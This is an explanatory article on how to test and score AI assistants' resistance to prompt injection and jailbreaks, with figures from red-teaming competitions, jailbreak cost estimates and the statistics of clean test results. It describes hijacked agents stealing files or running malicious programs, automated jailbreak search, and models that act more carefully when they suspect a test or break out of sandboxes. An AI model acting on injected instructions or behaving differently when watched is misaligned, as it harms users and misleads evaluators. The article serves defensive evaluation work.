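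CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are useful mainly because they show what determined people can find against models that already resist known static attacks. Competitions also reach more people than any company could hire. Gray Swan (2025) reported that an earlier challenge, in spring 2025, drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and produced 62,000 successes for $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. Few experts would work for that, so the figure mostly reflects the generosity of volunteers and is a poor guide to what an attack would cost a criminal.

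Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. According to the Beam report, it ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. The scenarios focus on irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments. Beam is also a target in a three-week public bounty for prompt injection against production agents, in which participants attack models inside the software that real customers use. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but as a co-sponsor it has an interest in saying so. The bounty was still running when the report appeared in November 2026, and the report includes no results from it. Those results should be more useful to a buyer than the earlier competition's, because a buyer installs a product with its filters on.

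### Hours and dollars per successful attack

If every model eventually fails, the effort needed to make it fail becomes the more useful measure. UK AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. For the two models mentioned earlier, released half a year apart, this took ten minutes and more than seven hours. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the faster expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the slower one had to invent a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

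More recent figures are still in hours. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team sometimes uses its own program to send a model thousands of questions, so an hour of an expert's time can include a lot of automated work. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

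OpenAI had also run its own automated search for jailbreaks, which the news site Forkast puts at more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class graphics processors. That would cost over $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. People outside the company still found attacks in hours, which suggests that even a very large automated search doesn't replace human experts.

The number of hours needed to break a model is an awkward measure because it depends on who is attacking. An expert who broke last year's model has an advantage against this year's, and the result of a single timed attempt may depend heavily on luck. The measurement can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next attacker may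 need only the time it takes to run it.

Attacker strength is easier to compare when it is measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. It broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions.

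Finding an attack that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who runs the software without much thought. For some models, an expert who learned from the results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

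FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the price of finding an attack depends on the attacker. A specialist who finds a jailbreak within hours, as UK AISI's did before launch, would cost far less than $14,000. The released model may be harder to break than the versions UK AISI tested, because OpenAI had taken measures against the attacks it knew about. But AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got the released model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's figure is the price of finding an attack in one particular way, as the organisation points out, but a thief will use whichever way is cheapest.

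Developers sometimes offer a bounty to anyone who can break their safeguards. Anthropic ran two such trials of constitutional classifiers, a system of filters. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 the company put a revised version online for about a week. Of 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours, four got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first version had refused too many harmless requests, so the revision may account for part of the difference. But the total effort was similar in both trials, and a different group got a different result, so Anthropic couldn't have concluded from the first group's failure that the next few hundred people would fail too.

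The number of hours spent on testing also means little if nobody reports the results. Reflection paid two companies for 1,500 hours of attacks on Beam and its precursors. The work covered 13 kinds of harm, or about 115 hours for each if the testers divided their time evenly. Reflection used the failures from earlier rounds to train the model further, which is a sensible way to improve it, but those rounds tested versions that the company never released. To judge the finished model, a buyer needs to know how many hours testers spent attacking that version and how many attacks worked.

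### Matching the attacker to the claim

The test attacker should have at least as much access, knowledge, skill and time as the real attacker described in the claim. If a vendor claims only that employees can't misuse the assistant with jailbreaks they find online, the tester needs only a recent list of public jailbreaks and some simple rewordings. For the claim about the Contracts folder, the tester needs an experienced attacker with his own copy of the assistant and an automated search program. The attacker practises on the copy for as long as the claim's eight-hour limit allows, then sends up to 200 emails to the assistant under test. This whole process counts as one attack, and the tester has to repeat it enough times to estimate how often it succeeds.

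It is reasonable to give the test attacker some advantages on top of this. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly which defences a system uses. A criminal might spend weeks finding this out, but the buyer would have to pay a tester by the hour to do the same. Attack tools also improve, so if the claim has to hold until the next test, the test attacker should be somewhat stronger than today's criminals.

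An obvious objection to testing with a very strong attacker is that it will beat every system. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and every model in Gray Swan's competition failed. If all the assistants on the market fail the test, the buyer can't use it to choose between them.

This is a good objection to combining an unlimited budget with a pass-or-fail result, but it has much less force if the tester records how much effort each success took. The cost of a successful attack ranged from $58 to more than $14,000 across FAR.AI's four models, and the rates in Gray Swan's competition differ by a factor of 17. Tests with weak attackers can also fail to distinguish between models, as when Reflection's static test gave eight models the same perfect score.

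The ranking can still change with the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the most vulnerable model in live attacks by people, but when Gray Swan reran its collection of successful attacks, Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse than Gemini. The buyer should therefore rely on a ranking whose attackers resemble his own. Even the top-ranked assistant may not be secure enough. If the best of four assistants is typically hijacked after six hours and the claim must hold against an attacker who has eight, the buyer should either reject all four or limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

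## Running the test and scoring it

If no attack succeeds, the assistant may be secure, or the test may not have worked. For example, if a spam filter at the testing firm deletes the hostile emails before they reach the assistant, the totals look the same as if the assistant had ignored them. The following procedure, written for the claim about the Contracts folder, helps the tester notice such faults and lets someone else rerun the test.

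1. Freeze the system. The vendor changes nothing on the test copy until the test is over. The tester records the version and settings actually in use, covering every item that the claim lists.
2. Write down the claim and the scoring rule before the first attack. Besides what counts as a leak, the rule should settle how to count a trial in which the assistant crashes. A tester who decides this afterwards can choose the answer that suits whoever is paying him.
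3. Run the whole test on a system that the tester knows to be vulnerable, as a positive control. This could be the same assistant with an older model and no mail filter. If known attacks get the dummy file out of it about 30% of the time, the test should find roughly that rate. A result of zero means that the emails aren't arriving or that the scoring misses leaks. The tester should also send harmless emails, which should never score as leaks, and check that the assistant can do its normal work, since an assistant that has crashed leaks nothing.
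4. Attack, within the limits that the claim sets. One whole campaign of practice and up to 200 emails is one trial.
5. Repeat the trial, restoring the inbox, the files and anything the assistant remembers each time. The attacker should start each trial without knowing what worked in the earlier ones, because otherwise one lucky discovery could win all the rest. This is easy to arrange with an attacking program and hard with a small team of people.
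6. Score every trial by the written rule.
7. Check by hand all the reported leaks and a random sample of the reported failures.
8. Keep the attacks, the assistant's full outputs, the settings, the scoring software and a list of everything that went wrong.

A test can run with different settings from the ones the tester asked for. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's report on its tests of the model) corrects one such error. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first reasoning at length, but a changed default had switched the reasoning on.

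Some of the answers in a test may come from a different model. When a filter around Fable 5.1 flags a request as possibly helpful to a hacker, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one of the card's tests on coding tasks, 9.26% of prompt injection attempts succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and no attack on those succeeded. The combined rate is the right one for a customer whose product has the same fallback, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own.

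A realistic test inbox has also become more important. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

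### What happens when the attacker tries again

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If $k$ attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is $1-p$ multiplied by itself $k$ times, or $(1-p)^k$. The attacker succeeds at least once unless they all fail, so his chance is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This is where the 63% chance for 200 emails at a 0.5% success rate came from.

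The formula holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. Repeatedly sending one email to freshly restored copies of the same assistant comes close to meeting these conditions. But most published rates are averages over different tasks, and for those the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose an attack works half the time on one assistant in ten and never on the other nine. The average rate is 5%, and the formula gives an almost certain chance of success within 200 attempts. But repetition helps only against the weak assistant, so the attacker never gets into more than 10% of the assistants, however many attempts he makes.

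The formula also overstates the danger if the company notices the first few emails and blocks the sender. It understates the danger if the attacker learns from his failures, because his later emails are more likely to succeed than his first.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a January 2025 experiment in which the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, measured how repeating attacks affected their success against an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in a simulated office, where it came across hidden instructions to do one of five malicious tasks. These ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. On average the attacks worked 57% of the time on the first attempt. When the testers made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%.

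Later tests of Claude models show a similar pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from the September card. The fourth column gives the formula's result for the one-attempt rate.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
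|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, although rounding alone could explain the difference in the last row. For Opus 4.5, extrapolating from one attempt to 100 would have predicted near-certain success for the attacker, when the measured rate was 63%. If a claim allows the attacker 200 emails, the tester should therefore send 200 rather than extrapolate from fewer.

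The tester should also report how often whole attacks succeed, not just single attempts, because the claim is about whole attacks. In the coding test in Anthropic's card, Gray Swan's attacking program Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol are harder to use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the result OpenAI published in October as a single percentage. It may mean that 2.87% of single attempts succeed. In that case, an attacker with 15 attempts would still succeed only 2.87% of the time if the defense fails every time in the same few scenarios and never in the others, but 35% of the time if the attempts are independent.

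Some earlier OpenAI models have figures by number of attempts because Gray Swan tested them alongside Anthropic's. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, which gives attackers' success rates within 15 attempts as 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, Gray Swan (2026) started a public tracker of such results, which it funds itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI labs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

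### When two attack success rates can be compared

The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 in September and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon in December do not by themselves show which is more secure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates make the mistake of ranking systems on such figures alone. The paper treats a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goal and resources, the conditions of the attack, what counts as success, and how the tester combines repeated attempts.

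They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Comparing the underlying probabilities must make sense, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. Running more trials reduces random error but cannot make up for a failure of either condition. The researchers liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Adding patients would not make that comparison fair.

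One paper's new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older method. For each request, the new method generated 392 responses and selected the most promising one to be scored, while the older method generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the difference may have come largely from the number of tries.

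Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different automated judges, but it suggests that anyone who reports the best of many tries should first measure how often repeating the plain request succeeds.

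The requests may also be poorly chosen. Of ten requests about political activities in the same set, the researchers found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine helpfully looks unsafe even though it hasn't clearly broken the policy.

Changing one thing about a test can reverse the ranking of two assistants, as the table shows with invented figures for assistants A and B. Instructions in the body of an email make A disclose a contract 2% of the time and B 6% of the time. Instructions in an attachment do so 12% of the time for A and 4% for B. In the first row, 80% of the hostile emails put the instructions in the body and 20% in an attachment, and a person scores the results. Each of the other rows changes one thing about this test.

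| Test | A | B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a contract, 20% attachments, scored by a person | 4.0% | 5.6% | A |
| Changed set of attacks: 50% attachments | 7.0% | 5.0% | B |
| Changed goal: the assistant sends the attacker any reply | 30% | 15% | B |
| Changed judge: a program that mistakes some refusals for leaks | 8.4% | 6.0% | B |

In the last row the assistants are unchanged, and the judge catches 90% of the real leaks from both. It also flags 5% of A's safe responses but only 1% of B's, perhaps because A names the file it is refusing to send. A buyer who worries about contracts should use the first row if his mail has about the same share of attachments as the test, and the second row if he expects half the attacks to use attachments.

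Rankings of real models have also reversed when the attacker became stronger. When Shade attacked the Claude models in coding tasks, 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Opus 5 did worse against this version, with a success rate of 90.93% compared with 56.87% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. The older ranking might therefore be more useful to a buyer who expects only casual attackers.

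The same model can get different scores on tests with the same name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in July, Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections found attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. In the September card, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reported, so the increase doesn't show that the models got worse. Comparing Opus 4.8's July rate of 5.5% with Opus 5's September rate would make the newer model look hardly any better, although its July rate was less than half the older model's.

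Using an identical list of attacks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Attacks developed against one model tend to work best on that model, so Anthropic leaves out of its results any models that were targets in the recent competitions. The models' protections may differ too. Anthropic ran the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but believes Gray Swan tested other companies' models as the public gets them, with whatever protections those include. Adaptive attackers are bound to use different attacks on different assistants, but the tester can still compare two assistants if the attackers have the same goal, skill, knowledge and budget against each.

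### Mistakes by the judge

A person can't read the results of 100,000 attempts, so testers often use a language model as a judge. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if $t$ is 76% and $f$ is 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for every system they compare.

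False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work. The judge that Lempinen and colleagues built for their jailbreak tests was right 92% of the time. Suppose a judge correctly labels 92% of leaks and 92% of failed attempts, and that 0.5% of attempts cause a leak. It will flag 8.4% of attempts as leaks, and about 19 in 20 of those flags will be false.

Rechecking each reported success removes most of these. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and rechecked each reported success by majority vote of a panel of three models. But rechecking successes can't find the 8% of leaks that the judge missed. If the judge reports no leaks, missed leaks are the only mistakes it can have made, so the hand check has to include attacks reported as failures.

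For the email assistant, an ordinary program can do much of the scoring. The tester puts a different made-up reference number in each dummy contract, and the program searches all mail that arrives at the outside address for those numbers. A match almost certainly means there was a leak. The program would miss a summary or translation that omits the number, so a person or a language model still has to read the messages.

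Scores for different harms should also stay separate. In the US AI Safety Institute's experiment, the 57% average combined tasks that differed greatly in seriousness. The agent seldom stole files, but it often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could have given an attacker control of the user's computer. An average that included many harmless emails could make the agent look more dangerous than it was, or hide a serious weakness.

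### Mistakes in the testing software

The software that runs the test can produce wrong numbers without any sign of trouble. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented this in their own work. They had written software to audit five well-known AI safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and social bias, on two small open models. It made changes to the questions and checked whether a model's score changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. They found five kinds of fault:

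- Some changes never reached the model. In two of the tests, one type of change to the layout of the questions had no effect on what the model received in 100% of cases. A check in a different part of the software had put the figure at 0.2% and 1.8%.
- A program that picked the answers out of one model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong.
- The scoring didn't follow the rules of the original test. One model got 99% on a bias test because the software counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
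- The calculation of statistical uncertainty treated the original and changed versions of a question as if they were unrelated.
- The summary figure had no single meaning. On one test, a low value could mean that the model was fair or that the test was broken.

While fixing the first fault, the researchers introduced another that made some scores look perfectly stable. They noticed it only because they inspected the raw outputs behind individual results.

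A similar fault in a security test could be dangerous, because an attack that never reaches the model counts as a failed attack. The positive control should reveal the fault if it runs on exactly the same software as the real test, and the tester should run it again after every repair. The control is less likely to reveal a fault that affects only some attacks, such as one that drops every attachment, so it should include at least one attack of each type.

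Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed. Two of the checks weren't yet in place, so none of their ten combinations of model and test could pass all six. Their study covers one team's software and no attacks, so it can't show how common such faults are in security testing, but they also occur elsewhere. The US AI Safety Institute had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo, a widely used set of hijacking scenarios, before its own experiment.

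The proposed error log, which auditors would publish with their results, is more useful to a buyer. Each entry gives the type of fault, when and how someone found it, which results it affected, and what the wrong number looked like. It also records whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair, how the team fixed it, how much the results changed, and whether any of the problem remains. A test report with a few such entries deserves more trust than one with none, since few projects of this size run without mistakes.

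### When the test environment isn't isolated

In 2026, some evaluations that should have been isolated could reach real systems. According to a commentary in the security magazine SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases where this happened. At least two of the affected organisations did not notice until someone told them. In another incident, an outside evaluator had misconfigured the environment. The evaluator later traced the cases its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one scenario.

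Such a fault can harm outsiders and also undermine the result, because the system was not running under the conditions the report describes. In a test of an email assistant, the "stranger's" address should belong to the tester, since an invented supplier may share its name with a real company. Before the first attack, the tester should also try to reach the internet from inside the environment, rather than rely on a diagram that shows it as closed.

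If someone discovers a fault months later, the evaluator has to work out which tests it affected. The commentary recommends a dated record for every run, containing:

- the version of the environment and of the software that ran the test
- the network access that was actually in force
- the list of systems the test was allowed to attack
- the configuration of the model and its safeguards
- whether the run shared equipment with other customers' tests
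- a reference to the stored evidence

If an evaluator learns that one version of the environment had an open connection, it can search these records for every run that used that version. Without the records, it may have to reconstruct the history from old messages and people's memories, and that may not be possible.

The commentary also proposes two additions to testing contracts. The first requires the evaluator to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment that the customer's test used, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. Ordinary clauses often require notice only if something went wrong in the customer's own test. The second entitles the customer to have the evaluator check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and report which ones the fault affected.

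These are one commentator's proposals, and evaluators may object to the cost or fear revealing other customers' business. The duty could be limited to serious faults in versions used in the customer's runs, and an answer such as "runs 12 to 40 used the faulty version" reveals nothing about anyone else. The right is worthless once the evaluator has deleted the records, so a buyer who plans to rely on a test for a year should have the contract require the evaluator to keep them at least that long.

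## What a test with no successful attack shows

If a tester sends the email assistant 520 hostile emails and no contract gets out, the attack success rate in the test is 0%, but the assistant's true rate could be higher. If 1 hostile email in 1,000 works, there is a 59% chance that 520 independent emails will all fail. A clean result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeded, can therefore rule out high success rates but not low ones, and a short calculation gives the boundary.

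### The rule of three

With $n$ independent trials and a success rate of $p$, all the attacks fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 520 clean trials, the limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The tester needs 2,995 clean trials to lower it to 0.1%.

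James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in the medical journal JAMA in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no reported complications. A surgeon whose first 30 patients all survived can rule out a death rate above about 10%, but not a rate of 5%.

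The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean this assistant has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the buyer knew before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, two-sided version. At the same confidence, its formula has 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the limit for 520 trials to 0.71%.

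In the claim about the Contracts folder, one trial is a whole attack of up to eight hours and 200 emails, and at most 1 in 20 attacks may succeed. The tester needs 59 trials with no successful attack, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. These could take 472 hours if people carried out all the attacks. A plan that allows one successful attack needs 93 trials. The tester has to choose the plan in advance and report every test. An assistant that fails in 6% of attacks would pass a single 59-trial test only 2.6% of the time, but a vendor who ran the test ten times would get at least one pass 23% of the time.

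The limit is also correct only if the scoring catches every leak. If the scoring catches only 80% of them, the limit for 520 trials rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

Upper limits are poor estimates of the actual rate, and adding them makes the error larger, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a tester checks ten kinds of harm with 300 clean trials each. The upper limit on each rate is 1%, so the ten limits add up to 10%. But if all ten rates really were 1%, the chance that all 3,000 trials would be clean is less than one in a trillion. The upper limit on the sum of the ten rates is still about 1%.

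*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in later calculations to be cautious may lead to worse decisions. It recommends starting from existing knowledge of the rate, because different ways of assuming no knowledge give conflicting answers. For 520 clean trials, two standard ways of doing so give average rates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

### How far a clean result should shift the buyer's belief

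The buyer also wants to know how much more likely the assistant is to be secure than it was before the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with the likelihood ratio. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system is insecure and attacks succeed at a rate $p_u$. Under the other, it is acceptably secure and they succeed at a lower rate $p_s$. In Kaur's examples $p_s$ is half of $p_u$, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

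$$\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{insecure})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{secure})}=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

For 520 trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A buyer who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance that the system is insecure from 50% to 44%, which is hardly worth the cost of the test. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the estimate falls to 7%. The same clean result is therefore much weaker evidence against a rare failure than against a common one.

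A tester can also start from the ratio he wants, $\tau$, and solve for the number of trials:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u-p_s}$$

To cut the odds that the system is insecure by a factor of ten, $\tau$ must be 0.1. The table gives some of Kaur's results. The second row uses a simpler standard, that a test of a system which fails at the stated rate should find no successful attack less than 5% of the time. Kaur calls such a result a false certification.

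| What a clean result should achieve | Trials at a 1% rate | Trials at 0.1% | Trials at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is insecure | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Each time the rate falls by a factor of ten, the tester needs ten times as many trials. AdvBench, a widely used public list of 520 harmful requests, is long enough for the first three rows at a rate of 1% but for none at 0.1%. If a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for a harm that is both rare and catastrophic, developers should stop building longer lists and look for a different kind of evidence.

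Comparing two systems can take a longer test than judging one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

People tend to assume that one successful attack is always stronger evidence than any number of failed ones. For claims about a rate this is wrong, and Kaur calculates where it stops being true. If exactly one of $n$ attacks succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

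$$\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

The first factor is 2 in Kaur's examples and counts against the system. The second is the reassurance from the $n-1$ attacks that failed. The table shows both results for 520 trials, with the secure rate always half the insecure one. (Kaur gives most of these figures in another unit. The 0.2% row follows from the same formulas.)

| Insecure rate | Ratio if no attack succeeds | Ratio if one attack succeeds |
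|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At 0.2%, a clean result cuts the odds of insecurity by a factor of 1.7, while one success raises them by a factor of only 1.2. At 0.1% the success is the stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the reassurance from the failed attacks cancels exactly half of the alarm from the success, measured in logarithms. That gives

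$$p_u \approx \frac{\ln(p_u/p_s)}{2n(1-p_s/p_u)} = \frac{0.693}{520} \approx 0.133\%$$

With 100,000 trials the crossing point falls to about 0.0007%.

Kaur's main example uses a 1% rate, at which a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure of the system. The table shows that both results are reassuring at that rate. An insecure system would have failed about five times in 520 trials and a secure one two or three times, so a single failure suggests that the system is secure. The same is true at any rate above about 0.27%. Rates between 0.133% and 0.27% are the only ones at which a single failure suggests that the system is insecure but a clean result is stronger evidence that it is secure.

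None of this helps a vendor who claims that no email can make the assistant leak a file, since a single leak disproves that claim.

### A campaign counts as one trial

In a test with a fixed list, each email can be a separate trial. An adaptive attacker reads the answer to his first email before he writes the second, so his emails aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, and considers counting single messages the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in his own favour. After 59 campaigns of 200 emails with no successful attack, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 5% per campaign. A vendor who counted the 11,800 emails as separate trials would report a limit of 0.025% per email, which makes the system look about 200 times safer. The test procedure also requires each new campaign to start from scratch.

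The calculation stays the same, with new rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of insecure systems that a campaign would break and $q_0$ the share of secure ones. Some secure systems do break, because "secure" here means that attacks succeed no more often than the claim allows. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If a campaign would break 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a system is insecure by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where one bit is a halving or doubling of the odds. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to supply as much evidence about a 0.1% failure rate. But an attacker's high success rate isn't enough to make a failure informative. A campaign that would break 90% of both kinds of system yields zero bits when it fails, because failure is equally likely for both. If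 it would break 90% of insecure systems and 85% of secure ones, five failed campaigns together yield 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the first campaign.

How many campaigns the buyer needs also depends on which insecure assistants he wants to rule out. Suppose attacks on a secure assistant succeed 5% of the time, the most that the claim about the Contracts folder allows. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that he has an assistant on which attacks succeed 90% of the time, rather than a secure one, by a factor of 9.5. If attacks on the insecure assistant succeed only 10% of the time, he needs 42 failed campaigns to cut the odds by as much.

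The tester can't learn $q_1$ from the clean result, so he has to run the campaign several times against a positive control, a system he knows to be insecure. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them. The number of runs also matters, because a small number leaves $q_1$ uncertain. If a campaign breaks the control in nine of ten runs, the best estimate of $q_1$ is 90%, but the 95% lower limit is only 61%. If $q_1$ is 61% and $q_0$ is still 10%, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is insecure by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.

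The control also has to resemble the insecure assistant the buyer fears. If the tester uses an old model with no mail filter as the control, he may break it every time and still miss a subtle weakness in a modern one. A better control is a copy of the current assistant in which a colleague has planted a weakness without describing it to the tester. Even this control gives too high an estimate of $q_1$ if the assistant under test recognises the test and behaves more carefully than the control did.

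The other rate, $q_0$, is harder to measure because nobody can be sure that a reference system is secure. A rough upper bound is enough, though, unless the campaign breaks a large share of secure systems. For example, lowering $q_0$ from 10% to zero only raises the factor from 9 to 10.

### Related attacks count for less

Fixed lists have a milder version of the same problem. Their authors often write a few dozen templates and produce many variations of each. If the assistant resists one email that poses as an invoice, it will probably resist the next nine, so ten such emails supply less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

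$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the average number of attacks in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 25 attacks per family and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 attacks are worth about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence, the beta-binomial, for the reported limit.

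A clean result contains no information about the correlation $\rho$, because all the outcomes are identical. Testers who use Kaur's reporting template are asked to estimate $\rho$ from the run or state an upper bound. After a clean run they can only state the bound, though results from the positive control can help set it.

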